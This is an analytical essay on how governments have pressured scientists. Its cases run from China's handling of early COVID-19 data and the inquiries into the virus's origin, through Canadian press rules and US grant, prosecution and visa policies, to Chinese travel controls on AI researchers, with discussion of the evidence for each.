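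The notice covered any information about the disease, so as written it was closer to ordinary secrecy than to pressure for a particular finding. In practice, it held back warnings more than reassurances. On 5 January Zhang warned the National Health Commission that the virus resembled SARS and probably spread through the air. The next day Xu Jianguo, who led the first team of experts that Beijing sent to Wuhan, told a Hong Kong newspaper that there was "no evidence of human-to-human transmission". Xu presumably had permission to speak. No government expert said publicly that the virus was spreading between people until Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS, did so on television on 20 January.

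Zhang's release broke the notice's rule. The Australian virologist Edward Holmes posted it for him on a website for virologists on 11 January, and health authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day. In February, the South China Morning Post reported that the Shanghai health commission had ordered the closure for "rectification" without giving a specific reason. Zhang later told TIME that the closure did not last long.

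The timing strongly suggests that the closure was a punishment, but probably for publishing without permission rather than for the finding. The Chinese CDC, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Academy of Medical Sciences published their own sequences on 12 January with the commission's approval, and none of them was closed. In April 2024, Zhang slept outside his laboratory in Shanghai after the centre that housed it told his team to leave. The centre said the building needed safety work and that it had offered him other space. No public evidence connects that dispute to his publication of the genome.

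### Frightened doctors and missing cases

The best-known reprimands came from local institutions. On 30 December Ai Fen, head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a patient's test result from CapitalBio, a Beijing laboratory, identifying the virus as SARS. It was in fact a related virus, but it was also dangerous. She sent the result to a fellow doctor, and it reached Li Wenliang, an eye specialist at the same hospital, who warned his former classmates in a private chat. Ai told the magazine Renwu in March 2020 that the hospital's disciplinary office had reprimanded her more harshly than ever before and accused her of spreading rumours. The interview soon disappeared from Chinese websites.

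Wuhan police summoned Li on 3 January and made him sign a statement that he had spread falsehoods. He caught the virus from a patient and died in February. A central government investigation found the reprimand improper, and in March the police withdrew it and apologised.

On 2 January, state television reported that eight "rumour-mongers" had been punished. Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told the Associated Press that this amounted to "intimidation of an entire profession". Consistent with his view, the Chinese CDC's internal bulletins registered no new cases for almost two weeks from 5 January, while hundreds of patients were appearing in hospitals and Hubei's politicians were holding their annual meetings.

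This silence then misled scientists in Beijing into treating a drop in reporting as a drop in infections. An employee told Kang that some CDC researchers took the lack of new cases, together with an unusual protein on the virus's surface, as a sign that the virus did not spread easily between people.

Fear among local officials explains some of the missing cases. Hospitals failed to report their patients directly to the CDC in Beijing as they should have, and the agency's head told The Independent that he had learned about the outbreak from the internet. But Beijing also made cases hard to count. A patient's sample had to go there for sequencing before the case was confirmed, and the expert teams looked mainly for severe pneumonia in people who had visited the Huanan Seafood Market. On 12 January Yuen's team confirmed the virus in six members of a family in Shenzhen, far from Wuhan. He says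 he told CDC offices at every level, but the national bulletins did not show these cases. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said that he could disclose information only once he had authorisation. The law did require this, though it also gave him a convenient defence.

Local fear therefore did more than the central notice to hide patients, but the notice did more to hold back the genome. National leaders also kept their own assessment quiet. On 14 January, the day after WHO announced the Thai case, the health minister, Ma Xiaowei, told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference to prepare for a pandemic. On 15 January Li Qun, the head of the CDC's emergency centre, told state television that the risk of sustained transmission between people was low. The agency had just put him in charge of a group planning its highest level of emergency response. President Xi Jinping warned the public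 on 20 January.

The Chinese government says it informed WHO and the world in an open and timely way. Ray Yip, who once headed the American CDC's office in China, called six days "not an unreasonable delay" and said officials were doing the right things in private. WHO's early praise is weaker support for the government's account, because in recordings of internal meetings WHO staff complained that they could not get basic data. Kang suggests they flattered China in public hoping to get more.

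### Permission to publish on the virus's origin

The emergency controls continued after the emergency became public. In April 2020 CNN reported that two Chinese universities, Fudan in Shanghai and the China University of Geosciences in Wuhan, had posted notices online about papers on the virus's origin. Fudan's notice described a system of prepublication review. A university committee, then the education ministry, and then a task force under the State Council, China's cabinet, had to approve a paper before the scientists could send it to a journal. Both universities removed the notices.

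That December, Associated Press reporters found the wider rule in internal documents from February and March 2020. All publication on the virus had to be coordinated from above, "like a game of chess", and scientists who published without permission and caused serious social harm would be held accountable. Fudan's notice required extra political approval for papers on the virus's origin but not for other COVID-19 research. That difference is hard to explain as quality control, though a government could defend some central checking in a pandemic because a bad paper can start a panic.

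It is much harder to show what the rule did to particular papers. The clearest delay involved the Huanan market, which Chinese CDC staff began swabbing on 1 January 2020. They did not post a paper on the results until February 2022, and foreign researchers could examine the genetic data for traces of animals only in 2023, when it appeared on GISAID, a database for sharing virus sequences. In June 2020, Wuhan University researchers asked the American sequence archive to remove data from early patients. The biologist Jesse Bloom recovered part of it the following year. The Wuhan researchers said they were moving the data to another database, and their published paper already listed the key mutations.

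There is no documentary evidence that a reviewer intervened in either case, and ordinary caution or slow work could account for some of the delay. Some inconvenient research was still published. In 2021 a team from Chinese and foreign institutions published a survey of 38 species sold live in Wuhan's markets before the pandemic, including raccoon dogs and civets, which can catch the virus. The review may have its largest effect on studies that scientists never started or never submitted, which leave no trace in journals.

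### What the inquiries asked for

WHO sent small teams to China in January and February 2020, but neither was sent to find the virus's origin. The first international study of the origin took foreign experts to Wuhan in early 2021. Its report, like INSAG-1 after Chernobyl, was a joint product of outside experts and the country under examination. The team called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Staff at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had assured the team that their procedures were proper, and the team did not inspect the laboratories. In August 2021, Peter Ben Embarek, who led the foreign experts, told Danish television that a Chinese counterpart had agreed to mention the laboratory hypothesis only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

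WHO's director-general set up a new advisory group of 27 scientists in November 2021. It met 52 times and published its findings on 27 June 2025 in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). It worked without original raw data from any source, and it listed what it had asked for:

| Requested | Outcome | What it could help to show |
|---|---|---|
| 508 virus sequences from patients in January and February 2020, already uploaded to a Chinese database | Not released | How early and how often the virus entered people |
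| Species, numbers and source farms of animals sold in Wuhan's markets, with test results | No precise data | Whether infected animals reached the market |
| Staff health records, safety audits and records of coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Wuhan CDC | Refused | Whether a laboratory had the virus, or staff fell ill, before the outbreak |
| Data behind American and German intelligence assessments | Not provided; Germany said its report was unfinished | Whether those governments had evidence that scientists lacked |

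The group concluded that the available evidence best supports an animal origin, but it could not rule a laboratory accident in or out. Three members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be named as authors. A fourth, Carlos Morel, made the same request and resigned two weeks before publication, and a fifth, from Cuba, objected to evaluating the laboratory hypothesis at all. The report gives no reasons for the withdrawals, so they are not by themselves evidence of state pressure.

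### How missing records affect the two hypotheses

Some of the evidence that the pandemic began at the Huanan market comes from the earliest patients. Of 174 known cases from December 2019, about a third of those with usable information had a link to the market, and many of the others lived nearby. Doctors were looking for market visitors, which would exaggerate the pattern, but the cases still cluster around the market when researchers leave out patients with a known link to it. Chinese investigators also found the virus in 73 of 923 samples from the market's surfaces and drains. Some of the positive samples came from stalls that also had genetic material from raccoon dogs.

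Yet no one has found an infected animal. All 457 animal samples from the Huanan market were negative, but few came from species known to be susceptible, and traders or officials had probably removed many live animals before the sampling. After SARS emerged, investigators swabbed animals at a market in Guangdong and found the SARS virus in 14 of 18. Nobody has published comparable tests from the farms that supplied the Huanan market.

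Supporters of the laboratory hypothesis point out that the outbreak began in a city with a leading centre for bat coronavirus research. The institute held a sample of RaTG13, one of the closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2. The two genomes are 96.1% identical, but they differ at more than a thousand of their roughly 30,000 letters, far too many for RaTG13 to be the direct parent of SARS-CoV-2. American intelligence agencies think a direct parent would probably be more than 99% similar. In 2023 they reported no direct evidence that any Wuhan laboratory had such a virus or had suffered a relevant accident. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards an animal origin, a view they had held with low confidence in their earlier assessment, while the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident.

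No evidence of an accident has emerged, but how much that should count depends on how likely investigators were to find it if there had been one. The formula used earlier for hidden reactor faults gives a rough estimate. Suppose, only for illustration, that an investigator starts by giving an accident a 20% chance. If full access to the records would expose an accident nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to 2.4%. If the investigator sees so little that an accident would be exposed only one time in ten, finding nothing lowers it only to 18.4%. Similarly, the failure to find an infected animal means little when almost nobody tested the right animals in time.

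China's refusal to share records also doesn't settle whether there was a laboratory accident. A government might withhold records to hide an accident or an illegal wildlife trade, or because it doesn't know what an investigation would find. American intelligence analysts suggested in 2021 that China resisted partly because of this uncertainty and partly out of anger at foreign political pressure. If there was no accident, secrecy has kept the Wuhan laboratories from using the best evidence to show it.

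The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson goes further, arguing in *WHO wordplay on COVID origins*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, that the advisory group should not have favoured an animal origin while so much evidence was missing. Some evidence suggests that the virus entered humans at least twice, which would be hard to reconcile with a single laboratory accident. Wain-Hobson disputes this evidence because the two early lineages differ by only two mutations. He is right that a count of published papers favours whichever hypothesis has data to publish. But the market evidence still supports an animal origin, and the group called its conclusion provisional.

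### Since the 2025 report

China's National Health Commission rejected part of the WHO advisory group's report. The commission said the group had found nothing to contradict the 2021 joint study, according to *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025), by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. This is hard to accept because the joint study called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, while the advisory group said it could not assess one. In an April 2025 white paper, the Chinese government had said that its part of the search was finished, that the virus had come from abroad on frozen goods, and that laboratories in other countries should be investigated. The advisory group found no new evidence for the frozen-goods explanation.

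The following February, twenty-three of the original members restated their position in *COVID's origins* (2026), published in *Nature*. In March, WHO was still asking China for the same market and laboratory information, according to ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026).

The American government has also withheld evidence about the origin of COVID-19. The Trump administration officially supports the laboratory hypothesis, but NDTV's *World Health Body Urges US To Share Covid Origins Intel* reported that WHO wrote to senior American officials for their intelligence and received nothing before the United States left the organisation in January 2026.

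That June the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released a set of documents. Her announcement, ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, presents a laboratory origin as fact and accuses Anthony Fauci, the former head of the American infectious disease institute, of hiding his role. Fauci has long maintained that the viruses studied in Wuhan with American money were too different to have become SARS-CoV-2. One of the documents is a May 2020 assessment from the Livermore laboratory. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, the assessment found that the Wuhan institute had the viruses, techniques and safety problems that an accident would require, but did not conclude that one had happened. To find out whether one had, investigators would need the institute's inventories and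 staff health records from 2019.

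## Grants, press rules and visas in Canada and the United States

Democratic governments seldom imprison scientists for their findings, but they employ many scientists, fund many more and decide which foreign scientists may enter the country. Canada and the United States have used all three powers in ways that made scientists more careful about what they said. The pressure was mild enough that scientists kept publishing and answered surveys about it, so researchers have been able to estimate its effects.

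### Canada's press rules

*Freedom of Expression Challenged* (Väliverronen and Saikkonen, 2020) counts Canada under Prime Minister Stephen Harper (2006–2015) among the countries that significantly restricted what scientists in state research institutes could say. In 2007 the environment ministry, Environment Canada, told its scientists to pass journalists' requests to communications staff, who could ask for written questions, approve the answers or choose someone else to give them. Other departments had similar rules.

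The rules covered interviews rather than scientific papers. In January 2011 Kristi Miller, a geneticist at the fisheries department, published a study in *Science* on why so many salmon in the Fraser River were dying before they could spawn. The Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, refused journalists' requests to interview her. Officials said this was because she would testify at a public inquiry into the salmon.

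An internal Environment Canada analysis that leaked in 2010 found that press coverage of climate science had fallen by more than 80% under the new rules. Delays could cause such a fall even if officials refused few interviews, since a reporter whose deadline has passed will quote someone else. The government replied that ministers were the main spokespeople for their departments and that its scientists still published and gave interviews. On paper, the rules applied to every subject, so the fall in climate coverage doesn't by itself show that staff used them against unwelcome findings.

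### The union survey of 2013

In June 2013 the polling company Environics Research surveyed federal scientists for their union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, which published the results as *The Big Chill*. Environics invited 15,398 scientists, researchers and engineers in more than 40 departments and agencies, and 4,069 (26%) answered.

| What respondents said | Share of respondents | Minimum share of everyone invited |
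|---|---|---|
| They could not speak freely to the media about their work | 90% | 24% |
| They would face censure or retaliation for publicly criticising a harmful decision by their department | 86% | 23% |
| Someone had stopped them answering the media or the public in the past five years | 37% | 10% |
| Someone had asked them to leave out or alter information for non-scientific reasons | 24% | 6% |

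The last column assumes that none of the 11,329 people who didn't respond would have said yes. If all of them would have, the bottom row would show 80% instead of 6%. Environics gave a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, but this covers only chance variation in a random sample, not the possibility that angry scientists were more likely to respond or frightened ones less likely. The union was also fighting the government over job cuts at the time, so its members had another reason to complain.

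Even the minimum is serious, because nearly a thousand people reported a request to change information. The survey doesn't show who made those requests, whether the scientists complied, or how often an author mistook ordinary editing for political interference. The first and third rows show that more than twice as many scientists felt unable to speak as had been stopped from speaking. Some had probably never had a call from a journalist, and others had seen what happened to colleagues like Miller.

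A new government lifted the restrictions in November 2015. When the union repeated its survey in 2017, 53% of respondents still felt that they could not speak freely to the media, down from 90% four years earlier. The drop is better evidence than either figure alone, because the kind of person who answers a union survey probably changed little in that time. The remaining 53% suggests that some of the caution continued after the rules ended, though some managers may have kept applying them.

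### What volunteers can and cannot show

Väliverronen and Saikkonen used two online surveys of Finnish researchers, which anyone who found the questionnaire could answer. The 2015 survey produced 350 complete responses and the 2017 survey produced 255. Nobody knows how many people saw the questionnaires and ignored them, so, unlike for Canada, one cannot calculate even a minimum share. The two researchers accept that the surveys are not statistically representative and mainly use the written comments.

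Such comments can show that a kind of pressure exists and how it works, and investigators can then check individual cases. One Finnish case they describe became public without a survey. In 2010 researchers at VTT, a state research institute, accused its managers of silencing them. One had received a written warning after giving a parliamentary committee expert evidence on new nuclear power stations. The parliamentary ombudsman investigated and affirmed that the constitution protected the researchers' freedom.

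People who are afraid may also lie to a survey. Pollsters can reduce this problem by asking each respondent to toss a coin in private, say "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell what a particular "yes" means. If the true share of people who have altered a report is *s*, the share who say "yes" will be

0.5 + 0.5*s*

so if 62% say "yes", the true share is about 24%. The method needs a large sample, since in this example it more than doubles the margin of error, and it does nothing about people who never answer.

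### Scientists of Chinese descent

The American Justice Department launched its "China Initiative" in November 2018 to catch people stealing technology and trade secrets for China. It accused several of the university scientists it prosecuted of hiding from American agencies that they had Chinese positions or funding, not of spying. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer in Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the next month. It denied that prejudice had influenced its cases but accepted that the programme had created a harmful impression of bias.

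Xie and colleagues, in *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent who held tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. They collected the answers between December 2021 and March 2022, as the initiative was ending:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers.
- 65% worried about collaborating with China.
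- 61% had thought about leaving the United States.
- 45% intended to avoid applying for federal grants.
- 42% were afraid to conduct research.

The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group formed in response to such prosecutions, helped to run the survey, and people who felt threatened may have been more likely to take part. There was also no matching survey from before 2018. Intentions are weak evidence because scientists who plan to avoid federal money may change their minds when their laboratories run short, so Xie and colleagues also traced scientists' addresses through more than 200 million papers. They found a steady rise in the number returning from the United States to China. Both the prosecutions and better jobs in China could explain part of that rise.

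The China Initiative punished scientists for undeclared ties to China regardless of their findings, so it did not press them to reach a particular result. It could still change what they studied, because a physicist who gives up federal grants and Chinese co-authors will probably have to give up some research questions too.

### The list of flagged words

In January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, which the orders described as wasteful and as illegal discrimination. Federal agencies began screening research grants, and newspapers published lists of words that reportedly attracted attention, among them "women", "diversity" and "climate crisis". These lists were not official, and using a listed word did not automatically mean losing a grant. By January 2026 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American research,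 had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants.

*Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) tested whether economists changed what they wrote. Economists usually post "working papers" before a journal reviews them, so a change shows up quickly and editors can't have caused it. The study collected papers posted from January 2020 to June 2026 in three large series, including about 15,000 by American teams and 2,900 by British ones, and searched their abstracts for 197 flagged terms and their variants. Many of these terms have other meanings in economics, where "equity" can mean shares in a company and "race" a contest, so the study used a language model to check whether each term referred to gender, race or the environment.

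The study then divided American universities at the median by the share of their research spending that came from the federal government. A paper counted as highly dependent if at least half its authors worked at universities above the median. If *H* is the share of highly dependent papers that use a flagged word in one of the three sensitive contexts, and *L* is the share among other American papers, the effect is

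(*H* after − *H* before) − (*L* after − *L* before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all American economists equally, such as a change in academic fashion. It also removes any self-censorship common to both groups, so the result measures only how much more the dependent group changed.

| Comparison | Change in the share of papers, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Highly dependent papers against other American papers | −2.7 | 0.025 |
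| Highly dependent papers against British papers | −3.0 | 0.068 |
| The same author before and after, grouped by his or her own university | −1.2 | 0.22 |
| The same author before and after, grouped by the paper's whole team | −2.7 | 0.047 |

A year-by-year version of the first comparison gives a drop of 2.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.052. This means that if there were no real effect, the chance of finding a difference at least this large would be 5.2%. About one paper in nine used a flagged word in a sensitive context over the whole period, so this drop would be very roughly a fifth of such papers.

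These results are suggestive but not very strong. The two main estimates were 3.4 and 3.9 points in a version of the study dated July 2026, and a revision reduced them to 2.5 and 2.7. The third row of the table is the most worrying, because it uses each author's university from before 2025, which the author could not have changed in response to the policy, and its estimate is small and could easily be chance. The fourth row is stronger, but authors choose their co-authors. The share of sensitive papers from less dependent universities may also have risen slightly, which would widen the gap without anyone censoring themselves, though those papers showed no change relative to British ones.

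Rohner and colleagues also tested the main comparison by randomly relabelling the universities 100,000 times, and got a gap as large as the real one in only 4.5% of the draws. The result stayed about the same when they accounted for the politics of each university's state, the rank of its economics department, or its own decisions to close diversity offices. It depended on the federal share of a university's research money rather than the total amount. When they simply counted flagged words in abstracts, whatever their meaning, they found no difference between the two groups.

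The effect remained when the study excluded the 17.7% of American papers that acknowledged money from a federal agency, so it was not limited to researchers with a federal grant at stake. The study found no further drop after a university announced layoffs or a hiring freeze because of federal cuts. These results fit self-censorship by researchers who worry about their university or their future funding. They would also fit quiet advice from administrators, which the study could not observe.

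### Missing words and missing research

An economist who fears the list of flagged words can abandon a topic or describe it in other words. To distinguish between the two, Rohner and colleagues checked whether gender, race or the environment was a paper's main question or a side issue. About half of the estimated decline came from papers with one of these topics as their main question, which can hardly avoid the flagged words. But neither half was statistically significant by itself, and a paper that avoided every flagged word would not have been counted.

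They also had the language model decide what each abstract was about without seeing the list of flagged words. This made little difference for gender and race, where 85% of papers used a flagged word anyway, but only 25% of papers on the environment did. In environmental contexts, highly dependent universities' use of flagged words fell relative to other American universities, but the share of their papers on environmental topics hardly changed. Their researchers may have chosen safer words rather than different topics. The numbers are small, though, with only 44 papers from these universities using a flagged word in an environmental context from 2025 onwards.

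A study comparing American and British economists gives some evidence of lost research. After 2024, American economists' output of papers with sensitive content fell by about a fifth relative to British economists', while their output of other papers fell by about 3%. The difference between the two declines is just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and the study found no such difference between more and less dependent American universities. The study also covers only eighteen months, and economists often work on a paper for years before they post it, so the effect of abandoning a project in 2025 might not appear until 2027 or later.

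The word list also differs from most of the pressure on nuclear scientists because it applies regardless of what a paper concludes. A paper that finds discrimination against women uses much the same words as one that finds none. The list could therefore discourage research on whole subjects, but it gave economists little reason to reverse a result.

Scientists report much larger changes when asked directly. *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation* (Matias, 2026) cites a representative survey of American scientists from January 2026, in which 47% said they had reframed their work and 36% said they had abandoned plans for at least one project because they feared negative consequences. These figures are consistent with the small effect among economists, because the survey covered other fields, some of which depend far more on federal grants, and included changes common to scientists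 at all universities, which the comparison between universities subtracts.

### Visas for people who study online falsehoods

Researchers who study false and abusive content on social media already faced pressure before the visa policy. A House of Representatives subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2023, on the theory that its research was censorship. The observatory lost its funding and leadership and wound down under pressure from that inquiry, demands for documents and private lawsuits. Hess studied American scientists working on chemicals and climate change and found that hostile demands for records affected both government and university scientists, while threats to employment mainly affected those in government.

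On 28 May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions on foreign officials responsible for censoring speech in the United States. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), the internal memorandum behind the policy gave examples of such censorship, including threatening to arrest people for what they posted on American platforms and fining the platforms. In July 2025 the State Department used the policy against a Brazilian Supreme Court justice and several of his colleagues.

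In December the State Department extended its visa restrictions to private individuals. A cable told consular officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, countering misinformation or content moderation (deciding which posts a platform removes, hides or labels), and to try to refuse visas to those who had. The government has acknowledged the cable but not released it. On 23 December Rubio barred five people from the country. One was a former European commissioner who had warned the platform X about penalties under European law. The other four led private organisations that reported on hate speech, rated news sites for disinformation or helped victims of online abuse. One of them, Imran Ahmed, was a permanent resident of the United States, and Rubio declared him deportable.

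The government said it was defending Americans' free speech against foreign censorship. Earlier that month the European Union had fined X about $140 million for breaking its transparency rules, which Rubio called an attack on the American people. In court the government argued that the policy punished conduct, not opinions, and that judges should defer to the executive on immigration. Radsch (2026), a member of the coalition that brought the case, reports in *Dispatch from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* that the government's lawyer said at a hearing in May 2026 that the people targeted had worked for or with foreign governments. The lawyer also told the judge that someone who merely argued for content moderation had "nothing to fear".

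### The researchers' declarations

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026), which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued on 9 March. To show that the policy had harmed it, the coalition submitted sworn declarations from researchers and its own staff. An anonymous foreign researcher, "Member A", had skipped the coalition's 2025 meeting in Berlin for fear of being refused re-entry to the United States. Emma Briant, a British scholar at the University of Notre Dame, said she censored herself in her writing and speaking. The coalition's staff reported that members had refused to put their names to its annual report, asked to be removed from its website and stopped signing in at meetings.

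Matias, who also gave a declaration, describes an early-career computer scientist whom he calls Blake. Blake was about to look for a job in a field where employers value talks at foreign conferences, but stayed in the country and "shifted the focus of [their] research". Matias points out that hiring committees may then prefer candidates whom the policy never threatened and who therefore look more productive. The government could thus influence who leads the field years later, even if every committee applied its rules fairly.

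The declarations are useful evidence, but they cannot show how common such fear is, because the coalition chose the witnesses and needed to prove harm to win. The government dismissed the fear as unsupported anxiety. The fear is more believable, however, because Briant drew attention to herself by testifying under her own name, and the coalition planned to hold two annual meetings, one abroad and one in the United States, at an extra cost of tens of thousands of dollars. The declarations are clearest about travel, public speaking and changes of topic, but they don't identify a particular result that anyone reversed or suppressed.

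### The order of July 2026

On 14 July 2026 Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy while the case continued. He agreed that the government could legitimately respond to foreign officials who used state power against Americans' speech. But the government had not connected any of the private researchers or nonprofit leaders to such power. When Boasberg asked about this, the government's lawyer replied that he did not have the full records of those decisions.

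The judge found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because it burdened only one side of a public debate. Foreigners who called for less content moderation had less reason to worry. The visa policy came closer than the list of flagged words to pressing researchers for a particular conclusion, because it depended on which side of the argument their work supported.

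The ruling is preliminary, and the judge did not decide whether the government's threats also amounted to unconstitutional coercion. He also did not order officials to admit anyone or cancel any individual decision, including those against the five people named in December. The two sides then argued over what the order covered, and the judge partly granted the coalition's request to clarify it. In late October 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition, still described the policy as suspended and listed no appeal on its case page, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

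## Travel controls on China's AI researchers

China's government has limited which of its AI researchers may leave the country. According to press reports, officials were advising researchers against trips to the United States in early 2025 and have since begun requiring permission for any trip abroad. A regulation in force since 15 September 2026 also allows the government to impose exit bans on people who break technology export rules, which stop them from leaving the country.

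The main reported aim of the travel controls is to keep know-how in China. Judging whether they also discourage warnings about dangerous AI requires knowing how much Chinese developers disclosed before the controls began.

### The controls and the evidence for them

| Made public | Control | People affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Advice against travel to the United States and its allies | Leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers | Unnamed sources |
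| March 2025 | Employer holds passports | Some DeepSeek staff | Unnamed sources; unclear who gave the order |
| 25 March 2026 | Exit bans | Two founders of Manus | Three unnamed sources |
| 26 May 2026 | Official approval before a foreign trip | Key AI staff at private companies | Unnamed sources |
| 31 July 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology export rules | Any Chinese citizen | Published regulation |
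| Late September 2026 | Official approval before a foreign trip | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Unnamed sources |

The Wall Street Journal published the first of these reports. In a summary for Reuters, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, Timsina (2025) wrote that officials feared travelling experts might reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that the United States might have executives arrested as bargaining chips, as they believed it had done with a Huawei executive in Canada. People who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. The Chinese government's information office did not immediately answer Reuters. GZERO Media (2025) noted that there was no official ban, only warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and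 Zhejiang province.

The controls may predate the first report of them. The Journal's sources said the founder of a major AI company had cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing.

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for its R1 model. The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* later cited three people who said that company executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. Two others said that the Zhejiang government was screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. NDTV, relaying the same report, added that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the staff's passports. But The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* said it was unclear whether the order came from the company or the state,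 or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected. The company may have wanted to stop rivals from recruiting its engineers, so the restrictions may not have been a result of state pressure.

The government was more clearly responsible for the travel restrictions in the Manus case. Manus began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore and sold itself to the American company Meta for 2 billion dollars. According to a Financial Times account relayed in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), China's economic planning commission summoned two Singapore-based founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and told them they could not leave China. When a reporter asked about the bans the next day, the foreign ministry's spokesman answered, "I'm not familiar with that," and referred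 him to the "competent authorities", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on March 26, 2026*.

The two founders were in trouble over a sale, not a scientific finding, but other founders and researchers could still see what might happen to someone who displeased the government.

In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad. Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, says Reuters repeated the story but could not immediately verify it. China had long restricted travel by academics and managers of state companies. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, thought extending the restrictions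 to private companies was new, but could not tell whether the rule applied by seniority or by job. Neither *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on May 26, 2026* nor the ministry's transcript for the next day includes a question about the rule, so either nobody asked or the ministry left the exchange out.

The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that leading researchers at more companies were handing their passports to their employers. It dates the DeepSeek case to 2026 instead of 2025, so its account needs confirmation from another source.

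*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), another Bloomberg story, carried by The Business Times, reports the rule for relatives. Officials had already told several people that their families needed permission even for short trips, and planned to add more names over time. It was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone under the earlier restrictions. The industry ministry did not reply to Bloomberg's fax.

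Bloomberg's May and September stories may share sources, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first. But the accounts are consistent with each other and with China's older practice. It is reasonable to believe that an approval system exists, but much harder to say how many people it covers or how often officials refuse.

### What the regulation allows

The regulation is the only control in the table whose text is public. Premier Li Qiang signed it, and Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) prints the Chinese text with a translation. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments may bar a citizen from leaving if the person has violated rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Article 6 requires officials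 to give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

Readers disagree about how far the regulation goes. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that officials may not ban someone from leaving the country merely because of their job or employer, and that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese body that advises companies on trade controls, reads it as a clear legal basis for banning anyone who might threaten national security, whether or not that person broke a particular export law. The wording supports the lawyers on the main point, because a ban requires a violation of one of the listed rules. But the list ends with the Chinese equivalent of "and other regulations", so officials can base a ban on many different rules.

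Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, notes that bans for technology violations have no fixed time limit. Article 4's other two grounds, border offences and harmful conduct abroad, carry bans of six months to three years.

The clause on conduct abroad may affect scientific warnings more than the clause on technology does. It applies to citizens who do something unlawful overseas that endangers China's "national security and interests". HRIC (2026), a brief from the campaign group Human Rights in China, stresses that Chinese diplomats and provincial governments would judge the person's conduct. A researcher who described a dangerous weakness in a Chinese model at a foreign conference could not be sure how they would judge the talk. The clause does not mention speech, though it might be applied to such a talk.

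The government gave broader reasons for the regulation. *New rules to cut overseas travel risks* (Yang, 2026) cites an official statement about new challenges in cross-border travel. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) is mostly about safety alerts for tourists and refers to the exit bans only as refined "restrictive measures". AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) leads with the bans.

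The regulation punishes people after a violation, whereas the reported approval rule applies to researchers who have done nothing wrong, so the regulation does not confirm Bloomberg's stories. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, a third set of rules, in force since 1 July 2026, restricts companies from sending technical staff abroad or training people there in connection with prohibited exports.

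### How a travel permit could affect a warning

As written, the approval rule resembles ordinary secrecy more than state pressure. A DeepSeek engineer needs permission to travel because of their job, regardless of whether the latest model turned out to be safe or dangerous.

The approval rule could still affect what people say, because officials decide case by case and presumably remember who has embarrassed them. Suppose a researcher values a foreign trip at 10 units, and officials approve 90% of requests from people who keep quiet but 60% from people who have issued an awkward warning. Speaking out then reduces the expected value of each request by 3 units. If a spouse and a child each want a trip worth as much, and officials treat them the same way, the total expected loss rises to 9 units. If officials refused everybody, a warning would not reduce anyone's chance of travelling. A permit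 system can therefore influence what people say more than a complete ban does, even though it restricts travel less.

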